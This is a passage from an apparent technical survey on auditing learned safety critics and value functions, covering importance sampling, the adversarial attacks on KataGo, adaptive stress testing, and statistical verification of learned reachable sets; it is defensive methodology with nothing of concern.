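$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is a rollout drawn from $Q$. The ratio is the rollout's weight. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ gives a positive probability to every failure that can occur under $P$. The auditor must also be able to compute the weights, which requires the normal probabilities of whatever the simulator alters.

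Suppose a strong gust hits a drone in one run out of 1,000 and causes a crash in 10 percent of those runs, so the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. The auditor raises the probability of a gust to one half and gives each run with a gust a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Among 1,000 rollouts about 50 crash, and the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of 14 percent. Reaching the same precision with plain rollouts would require about 530,000 of them.

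Now suppose the drone also crashes whenever a sensor drops out, which happens in one run out of 2,000. The true failure probability is then 6 in 10,000. If the auditor doesn't know about dropouts and leaves their frequency unchanged, the chance that none appears in the 1,000 rollouts is 61 percent. In that case, the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000, with the same small standard error. If one dropout does appear in a run without a gust, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate by 0.002, which is twenty times the contribution of all the gusts combined.

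The auditor can limit this mistake by reporting the two kinds of run separately. About 500 of the rollouts had no gust. If none of them failed, the $3/n$ bound allows a failure probability of 0.6 percent from other causes, sixty times the reported estimate. Raising the frequency of dropouts would narrow this range, but someone must first suspect that dropouts matter. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimation often requires a $Q$ that covers several separate kinds of failure, and a learned failure predictor can help construct one.

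*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treats the safety of a driving system as a problem of this kind. It estimates how often the shortest time to collision in a simulated drive falls below a limit under normal traffic. This estimate depends on the traffic model. If the model makes a dangerous manoeuvre too rare, the estimated risk will be too low. To audit a safety critic in the same way, the auditor would start every rollout from the state under audit and compare $\hat p$ with the critic's prediction.

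*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) is the work closest to a critic's safe sets. It searches for failures within candidate safe sets of starting states and bounds the error for a finite number of samples. Such a bound is necessary because the $3/n$ rule assumes rollouts from $P$, and a sample with no failures from a poorly chosen $Q$ may provide very little information about the real failure probability.

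## Searching for states where the value function is wrong

If a critic is far too optimistic in one of every 10,000 states, a random sample of 2,000 states will probably include none of them. A planner that uses the critic to compare 10,000 plans, each leading to an independently drawn state, still has a 63 percent chance of considering at least one plan that leads to such a state, and it will tend to choose that plan because the critic overrates it. An opponent who knows how to reach such a state can steer towards it in every game. The auditor therefore needs to search for errors deliberately as well as sample states at random.

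### What the search should maximise

For a reward critic with predictions $\hat V$, the search looks for

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{R}} \left[\hat V(s) - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the true value and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reachable states, meaning those that can arise while the audited policy acts. Without this restriction, the search could return a robot whose arm passes through its own chest. For a critic that predicts failure, the sign is reversed.

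The true value is unknown, so the search has to compare the critic's predictions with sampled returns, and noise in those returns can produce large gaps even if the critic is perfect. Suppose 1,000 states all have a true success probability of 0.5, the critic predicts exactly that, and the auditor runs 20 rollouts from each. The largest gap between the predicted and observed success rates will typically be about 0.35. Any state the search finds therefore needs new rollouts before the critic's prediction there counts as an error.

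Searching for states where an agent fails is different from searching for states where its value function is wrong. If a critic predicts a 90 percent chance of a fall and the robot falls nine times out of ten, the critic is right. Many published searches reward only failure and expose critic errors only as a by-product, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

### KataGo's confident losses

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The value head learns from the results of games that KataGo plays against itself. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

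In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network on any position, and did so to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Across 250 games against KataGo without search, KataGo's value head gave it a more than 99.5 percent chance of winning after its final move, but it won only 1.2 percent of the games. The adversary's own value head predicted a 98.6 percent chance of winning, close to the actual 98.8 percent, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions.

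A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against KataGo with the rule at 4,096 visits per move, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against normal KataGo. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 58 to 84 percent. But the adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

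In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted victory with over 99 percent confidence for most of the game, until the prediction collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. Wang and colleagues scored each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A prediction of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and a 99 percent prediction of victory in a lost game has a loss of 4.6. In the lost games, the average loss was above the self-play level for most of the game and approached it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. An audit that used only self-play games would have missed this higher loss.

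### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where this attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings but in a slightly different way.

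Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later KataGo networks that had been trained more on such positions, trained an adversary and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of the ring attacks, including the earlier attacks.

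| System attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
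| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47 to 75 percent doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The transformer's result is also less striking than it looks, because the transformer was trained briefly and its strength is closer to that of top humans than to KataGo's.

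Another adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network with a trick that needs no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Training against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding a new attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that combines convolutions with transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

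KataGo now trains transformer models, according to a September 2026 update on its training site. There is no known published test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The 2024 result gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will protect them.

### Correct for self-play or wrong about the position?

KataGo's value head is trained to predict who wins a self-play game. Its 99 percent win estimate may therefore have been accurate against an opponent that plays like KataGo and never sets this trap, or the network may have evaluated the position itself incorrectly.

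A Go expert's analysis of one game KataGo lost supports the self-play explanation for most of that game. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin, so a confident prediction of a win may have been right against its usual opponents. The prediction was wrong against this adversary because KataGo later missed the danger.

In 25 sampled defeats at 10 million visits, the last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the earliest possible capture. The expert also beat an independent KataGo-based program. That game was lost by move 189, after which no player could have saved the ring, but the program did not resign until move 237. A confident prediction that the losing side will win from such a position is wrong if both sides play well.

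That still doesn't prove the value estimate wrong for self-play, since a second copy of KataGo with the same weakness might fail to make the capture. The direct test is to restart from these positions many times with KataGo playing both sides. The retraining came close to this test. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reports that the value predictions for many ring positions shifted dramatically within two months of the change in training. The training targets were still the results of self-play games. If the old predictions had matched self-play results from these positions, training on the new games would have changed them little. However, KataGo's policy changed at the same time, which could account for part of the shift.

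Wu also edited positions by hand, and the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded. Three other Go programs he tested misjudged ring positions in the same way. He suspects that the network counts a group's liberties (the empty points next to it, without which it is captured) by passing running totals from stone to stone, and that in a ring it counts the same liberties repeatedly. He estimates that large rings of this kind occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so self-play does little to train the network to use a better method. The transformer's defeats suggest that convolutions are not the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is probably another.

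The evidence of misjudgement is clearer for the trick with the two stones. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions, although the rule decides the outcome.

An auditor can compare a program's moves with perfect play in completely solved games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes this comparison for Connect Four and Chomp and finds that a program trained much like KataGo can become strong in self-play without consistently making correct moves. In Go, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports severely wrong value estimates in a problem with a rare capturing pattern, which may have been too uncommon in the training data.

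Both explanations probably apply. The prediction was mainly wrong about the opponent until the ring could no longer be saved, and after that it was wrong about the board. An auditor would find the first error only by sampling games against that opponent.

### Failure predictors trained on weaker agents

Training an adversary takes a lot of resources, and a search gets little feedback when the agent almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, address this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. As the agent trains, they record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage.

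The search for failures of the final agent draws a batch of starting conditions from their usual distribution and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. Suppose one start in 1,000 always leads to failure. Random testing needs 1,000 episodes on average to find a failure. If the predictor ranks these starts highest and each batch contains 1,000 candidates, 63 percent of the search's episodes fail. The search works even if the predicted probabilities are far too high, because it uses only their order.

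The researchers tested a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright. For each task, the table gives the expected number of episodes before a failure (the median of five agents).

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time needed to train the predictor. Random testing of the humanoid would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

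The predictor can also choose the starting conditions for importance sampling. Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time then took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

If the final agent fails in a way that the weaker ones did not, the predictor may assign a low risk to the starts that lead to that failure. A search that always runs the highest-ranked start in a batch may then never test them. Importance sampling will draw them too rarely, so its estimate of the failure rate will often be too low. KataGo shows that failures can differ between versions of an agent. Early in its training, the ring adversary learned an attack that beat an old version of KataGo but did not transfer well to later ones. The attack that beat the latest version also worked poorly against the old one.

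Uesato and colleagues offer a few safeguards. Predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to starting conditions unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures. This takes at most about twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it won't reveal a kind of failure that the predictor misses and that is too rare for the random tests to find.

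An auditor of a safety critic should search for starts that the failure predictor scores as dangerous but the critic scores as safe. Picking the starts with the highest predicted risk mostly finds ones that a good critic also scores as dangerous.

### Adaptive stress testing

A starting condition is only one thing that can go wrong. Adaptive stress testing searches over everything the environment does during a run, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states, the aim is to find

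$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

The method looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A crash that needs two gusts, each with a probability of 0.01, has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000. The search ranks it above a crash that needs ten gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, which has a likelihood of 1 in 10 billion.

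*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how reinforcement learning can solve this problem. The search algorithm acts as the agent and chooses the disturbances, and the simulator returns their likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. In the usual reward, each step contributes the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the sum over a run corresponds to the product in the formula. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that a run that ends without a failure is penalized by its miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft stayed. The distance shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure, which a yes-or-no signal can't do. The paper applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, with a reward that also depends on the severity of the failure.

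*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision. A second version searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the existing system. The results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

An auditor can apply this to a safety critic by starting every run from a state that the critic rates as safe. If a safe rating means that no allowed disturbance can cause a failure, a single valid failure refutes the rating. If the critic instead predicts a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a crash sequence with a probability of 1 in a million doesn't contradict the prediction. To check the prediction, the auditor has to estimate the total probability of failure from that state, using ordinary rollouts or, if failures are too rare, importance sampling.

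### Searches aimed at the network's own errors

*Search-contempt* (2025) targets wrong predictions more directly by changing the search in chess-playing programs so that self-play visits more positions that the network misjudges. Ordinary search misses many of these positions because the best moves don't lead to them. In one example, the network gave a position a value of 0.004, which is practically even, but the position was objectively lost, with a value of −0.82. The method is meant to produce better training data, but an auditor could collect the same positions as test cases.

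A deeper search with the same network is a convenient reference, though it can share the network's errors. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion search visits in each of five positions that were its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that generate sequences of game moves. A second network predicts the board position from the first one's internal state, and an adversary picks the legal move that makes this prediction as wrong as possible. An audit could adapt this search to a value function by replacing the board prediction with a critic's value and the true board with sampled returns. The paper also includes an attack that picks the moves to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions whether or not the board prediction is wrong there,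 and a baseline of random moves. An audit needs a random baseline too, to show whether the search finds more errors than chance would.

A single search may also keep finding the same flaw. Wu expects any one adversary to settle on one or two weaknesses in KataGo and miss many others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations where an agent does badly, rather than the single worst one. It needs neither a trained adversary nor access to the agent's gradients, so it takes less compute than the attack on KataGo.

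### Interpreting found and unfound errors

An error confirmed by new rollouts proves that the critic is wrong in at least one reachable state under the stated policy and opponent. It doesn't show how often the critic is wrong, because the tested states came from a search for errors.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it appears. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders seemed fairly robust against their own adversaries. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three even when they searched heavily, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Against the final defender at 4,096 visits, a separately trained adversary won 4 percent of games, while the adversary from the nine rounds won 59 percent. An auditor who ran only the weaker attack would have thought the defender nearly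 safe at that level of search.

The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to an adaptive search either, because the search doesn't draw its tests from the distribution of ordinary runs. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at a given rate. A successful attack sets an upper bound on this amount, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower bound, because a better method might succeed with less. The most useful report of a failed search therefore states the method and budget, and shows that the same search could find errors deliberately planted in a similar critic.

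How much an error matters depends on how the system reaches the state where it occurs. If the system gets there only by chance, the error's frequency matters. An error that arises in one run in a million would still occur about once a day in a fleet of 10,000 robots that each make 100 runs a day. If a planner or training procedure optimises against the critic, the auditor has to sample the states that the optimiser selects. If an opponent can choose the state, how often it arises by chance hardly matters. Finding the ring attack took thousands of GPU days, but the Go expert then learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program without computer help.

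An error found only through a disturbance that can't happen outside the simulator deserves little weight by itself, but the same error may also affect states that can occur. The auditor can vary the state one feature at a time, as Wu did with the rings, to find the cause. The auditor can then count how many ordinary runs contain that cause and test the critic on them.

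## Bounding the error of a learned safe set

Random sampling from the states that a value function declares safe bounds the number of errors among them, whereas a search that finds no errors does not. Control engineers use this sampling to test a learned safe set and to shrink the set if it fails. They developed the method for a safety value that assumes the best possible control.

### Reachability values

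Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from known equations of motion, $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control, such as a steering angle. A function $l(x)$ measures the safety margin, often the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states, the reverse of the sign in *λ-Reachability*. With a final time $T$, the value is

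$$V(x,t) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau))$$

For each possible sequence of controls, the minimum is the smallest margin at any moment. The supremum is the largest value this minimum can reach, or approach, across all control sequences. If there are disturbances such as wind, the formula also uses the worst ones.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, and distance beyond the wall counts as negative, the value is 2 at 12 metres from the wall and −2 at 8 metres. The car hasn't hit the wall in either state, but at 8 metres a crash is inevitable. The zero level of $V$ separates the states that some control can keep safe from those that none can.

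The value function solves the equation

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u),\;\; l(x)-V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T)=l(x)$$

The first term is the rate at which the value changes under the best control, and the second keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. The solution also gives a controller that always picks the control that raises $V$ fastest. When $V$ is learned, this controller is called the induced policy.

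Standard solvers store $V$ on a grid. With 101 points per dimension, a system with three state variables needs about a million points, one with six needs a trillion, and one with nine needs $10^{18}$. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at randomly chosen points, so it needs no examples of correct values. The network first learns the final condition $V(x,T)=l(x)$ and then works gradually back to earlier times. The equation contains derivatives of $V$, so the network uses sine activations, which represent derivatives better than the usual activations do.

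In a three-dimensional pursuit problem with a known solution, DeepReach misclassified 0.43 percent of the volume. Bansal and Tomlin also solved a nine-dimensional problem with one pursuer and two evaders. Their solution includes states where the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, which analyzing each pair of vehicles separately would miss. But no grid solution exists in nine dimensions to check it against, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network's inevitable errors make safety guarantees difficult.

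### Counting violations in the declared safe set

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) bound the unsafe share of a learned safe set as follows.

1. Choose a threshold $\delta$ and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of states whose learned value at the start exceeds it.
2. Draw $N$ states independently from $\mathcal{S}$.
3. Run the induced policy from each state until time $T$ and record the smallest margin.
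4. Count the number $k$ of runs whose smallest margin is zero or less.
5. Find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{S}$ is unsafe, with confidence at least $1-\beta$. This is the binomial bound used for rare failures, with $\beta$ in place of 0.05.

The simulated dynamics are deterministic, so one rollout per state is enough. If the rollout stays safe, the state's true value is positive, because at least one controller avoids failure. If it fails, a better controller might have avoided the failure, so $k$ includes errors of the induced policy as well as states where failure is unavoidable, which is the right count for a user who will run this policy.

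Lin and Bansal set $\beta = 10^{-16}$. Without violations, the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le 10^{-16}$, which gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{16\ln 10}{N} \approx \frac{37}{N}$$

A million clean rollouts therefore show with near-certainty that at most 37 in a million states in the set are unsafe. At 95 percent confidence the bound would be 3 in a million, so requiring near-certainty raises the bound only by a factor of about 12.

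### Raising the threshold

If the safe set fails the test, the auditor can raise $\delta$ to leave out states with low values. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failed rollouts, draw a new sample from the smaller set, and repeat until a sample contains no failures.

To test this on a bad value function, they trained DeepReach for 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000 on a car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. After four rounds, the threshold had risen to 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25 metres. When they checked a million new states from the corrected set, about three in a million failed.

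Most of the original violations occurred near a single heading, but the higher threshold removed states at every heading. When Lin and Bansal sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set grew by 35 percent. Each group also gets its own guarantee, so a low average violation rate can no longer conceal a high rate in one group.

A single failure with a high learned value can raise the threshold enough to exclude a large region of mostly safe states. The 2023 method avoids this by allowing some failures, which weakens the guarantee. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, the assured volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space, while guaranteed safety fell from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

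After this exchange, the guarantee allows an unsafe share 26 times larger. The unsafe states may also be concentrated among the added states, which have lower learned values. Unsafe states in the larger set make up at most $0.81 \times 0.00026$, or 0.00021, of the state space. If they all lie in the added volume of 0.25, up to 0.08 percent of the added states are unsafe, more than 80 times the limit for the smaller set.

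Lin and Bansal also give an example with 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts. Without failures, that many rollouts would be just enough to guarantee 99.999 percent safety. With 731 failures, the formula gives about 99.97 percent, so the example probably describes the larger set.

A better value function can reduce this tradeoff. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the smallest margins from actual rollouts, weighting overly cautious errors a thousandth as much as overly optimistic ones. At 99.99 percent guaranteed safety, the volume rose only from 0.782 to 0.80 for the three vehicles, but from zero to 0.19 for a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones.

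### The conformal version

Scenario optimisation, the method behind these bounds, uses randomly sampled constraints to choose a quantity such as the threshold $\delta$, and bounds how often that choice will violate a newly sampled constraint. Conformal prediction reaches the same result by ranking the samples.

The auditor sorts the smallest margins from the $N$ rollouts. If a new state comes from the same distribution and there are no ties, its margin is equally likely to fall into any of the $N+1$ gaps between and around the sorted values. For a $k$ fixed in advance, it therefore exceeds the $(k+1)$-th lowest margin with probability

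$$\frac{N-k}{N+1}$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and $k=0$, this is 99.9 percent. However, it is an average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn, and the actual sample may be unusually favourable.

To account for this, Lin and Bansal use the full distribution of the safe share, which is a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. (Strictly, this is the distribution of the share of states above the $(k+1)$-th lowest margin.) The probability that such a variable falls below $1-\varepsilon$ is

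$$P\big(\text{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)\le 1-\varepsilon\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

Capping this probability at $\beta$ gives exactly the scenario bound. For 1,000 clean rollouts and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, up to 3.6 percent of the set may be unsafe, compared with the average of 0.1 percent. The difference comes entirely from the confidence level. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the version that uses a separate calibration sample, reduces to scenario optimisation in general, so an auditor who applies both methods to the same rollouts gains no additional evidence.

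### An average over sampled states

The guarantee limits the unsafe share of the set under the distribution the auditor sampled from, which is usually uniform. A deployed system doesn't visit states uniformly. If it visits no state in the set more than $c$ times as often as the auditor sampled it, the probability that a state it visits there is unsafe is at most $c\,\varepsilon$.

The factor $c$ grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose a system has nine state variables and its normal operation covers half the range of each. It then stays within $1/2^9$ of the state space, so $c$ can be as high as 512, and the bound of 37 in a million becomes 1.9 percent. With 40 variables, $c$ could be about a trillion and the bound would be useless.

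Safety filters make this problem worse. A common filter runs an ordinary controller until the learned value falls to the threshold, then switches to the induced policy. It therefore always intervenes near the boundary of the safe set, where even a small overestimate can make an unsafe state appear safe. Uniform sampling draws few states from this region, so an unsafe strip could be too thin to affect the bound but still cause most of the accidents.

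The auditor can instead run the ordinary controller in the simulator, save the state at the first switch to the induced policy in each episode, and start the verification rollouts from those states. The same formula then bounds how often the induced policy fails after taking over. The bound requires independent episodes, and the auditor has to repeat the test if the ordinary controller changes.

No amount of random sampling can rule out an arbitrarily small unsafe region. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on formal error bounds for learned reachable sets.

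### Thresholds chosen from the same rollouts

The binomial formula assumes that the auditor chose the set before seeing the outcomes. Trying many thresholds on one sample and reporting the largest set that passes is another case of multiple testing, so an unsafe set can pass by luck with probability greater than $\beta$.

The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one sample and test it on another. If the set fails that test, the auditor can correct for further attempts, or for trying many thresholds on the same sample, by dividing $\beta$ by the number of sets tested. For 100 sets at 95 percent confidence, this raises the bound when no rollout fails from $3/N$ to $7.6/N$. At $\beta=10^{-16}$, the bound rises from $37/N$ to $41/N$, a much smaller relative increase. $N$ counts only rollouts that start inside the set being tested.

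### The simulated dynamics

The rollouts use the same equations of motion as the training. If those equations leave out tyre slip or motor delay, the value function and its test share the error, and even a sample with no failures can't reveal it. *λ-Reachability* gives reason for caution, because its regression critic missed far more doomed states on the physical humanoid than in simulation.

Lin and Bansal also include no disturbances in their tests and leave the worst case to future work. An auditor who adds random gusts can use the number of failures to bound the average chance of failure under those gusts, but also needs an adversarial search if an opponent can choose the disturbance. The guarantee ends at time $T$, which may be only a second after the start.

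### Reachability with predictive control

DeepReach's training can fail badly even on a simple problem. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested a later version of DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling, in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. This version learned a far too optimistic safe set, no part of which passed verification. They warn that the training loss can be low even when the value function is far from the truth.

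Their solution adds training examples from model predictive control, which plans by simulating many sequences of controls. From each sampled state, the algorithm simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one whose smallest safety margin is largest, and repeats this ten times. Apart from errors due to the time steps, the result can't exceed the true value, which is the margin achieved by the best possible controls. The network then trains on both these examples and the reachability equation. A final stage adds a penalty when the network classifies a state as safe but the planner's best sequence from that state failed.

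The table gives the share of the state space that passed verification at 99.9 percent safety and $\beta=10^{-16}$.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Planner's examples only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3, including a fixed gain | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

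A verified volume of zero doesn't mean that every state is unsafe. The drone's true safe set covers 26.2 percent of its state space, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it. However, the horizons were only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, and the quadrotor's percentages are high partly because its failure set covers only about 3 percent of its state space.

### Safety and performance together

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, add a cost budget $z$ to the state. If $C$ is the total cost of a run and $g(x)$ is positive in failure states, their value is

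$$\hat V(x,z) = \min_u \max\left\{C - z,\; \max_{\tau} g(x(\tau))\right\}$$

A negative value means some control avoids failure and stays within the budget. The smallest budget that gives a negative value is the lowest cost at which the system can remain safe. Because a learned value may be wrong, Tayal and colleagues use one conformal test to tighten the safety threshold and a second to bound the loss in performance.

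Their safety algorithm tests many thresholds on one sample, and the published steps don't correct for the number of thresholds. The sum in the printed formula also stops one failure short of Lin and Bansal's. Taken literally, the formula would bound the unsafe share at practically zero after any sample with no failures, however small. An auditor should sum up to $k$ failures and divide $\beta$ by the number of thresholds.

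### Safety values inside learned world models

Engineers may not have equations of motion for a robot that relies on camera images. They can instead use a world model, which learns the dynamics from recorded data. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. Engineers can then train a safety value on the model's predicted rollouts, without running the robot.

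*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to let a user specify a failure with an image, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table. The system measures how similar an imagined state is to the image and trains a value function to estimate the closest approach to the failure under the best control. Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold so that it catches a chosen share of the states that the user considers failures. The filter then applies the same threshold to the learned value. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the similarity measure and that they assume the value function's errors are small. Training also uses a kind of discounted recursion that can place a state from which failure is unavoidable inside the safe set, even without learning error.

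A wrong world model can make the value overconfident. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) trained a model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The value function still reflected the old speed, so it indicated danger too late to prevent a collision. Two existing methods of detecting such errors also failed. One measures disagreement among several predictors, but the predictors all made similar errors. The other compares the value with its bootstrapped target, which came from the same wrong model.

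Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Recent errors determine a radius $r$, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction $\hat z$:

$$\bar V = \min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le r} V(z)$$

In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. They also ran 480 tests on a robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures. When the world model received delayed camera images, the best competing filter rescued half as many of the failed throws.

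This is good evidence that the correction helps, but Cao and Bansal state that it provides no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the robot arm settings, if new runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 75 percent chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of the time steps in a run of $T$ steps. Even when the radius is large enough, the value function may be wrong throughout the region within that radius. The filter's recovery actions can also make new runs unlike the calibration runs.

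Ahmed and Begum make a more limited claim in *TAIL-Safe* (2026), where they learn a safe set for robots that imitate human demonstrations. They train the value function on about 500 rollouts per task in a digital twin, a visual simulation built from photographs. They describe the result as empirical assurance and restrict it to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions.

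Lin and Bansal's procedure can't fill this gap with rollouts from a world model. A million clean runs there bound only the share of states that fail according to the model, so a model that always predicts the tomato will land in the bin would pass. The auditor needs runs on the real robot, which are far more expensive. A hundred clean runs from independently chosen starting states bound the unsafe share at 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, or at 31 percent with $\beta=10^{-16}$.

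## Auditing from recorded data without a simulator

A hospital can't return a patient to the same state 2,000 times, and a carmaker may have logs from its old driving software but no simulator good enough to test the new version. The auditor then has only records of what another policy did, called the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate the value of a different policy, $\pi$.

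A recorded return shows what followed from the behaviour policy's actions. If a doctor gave a low dose and the critic predicts the result of a high dose, the patient's recovery neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

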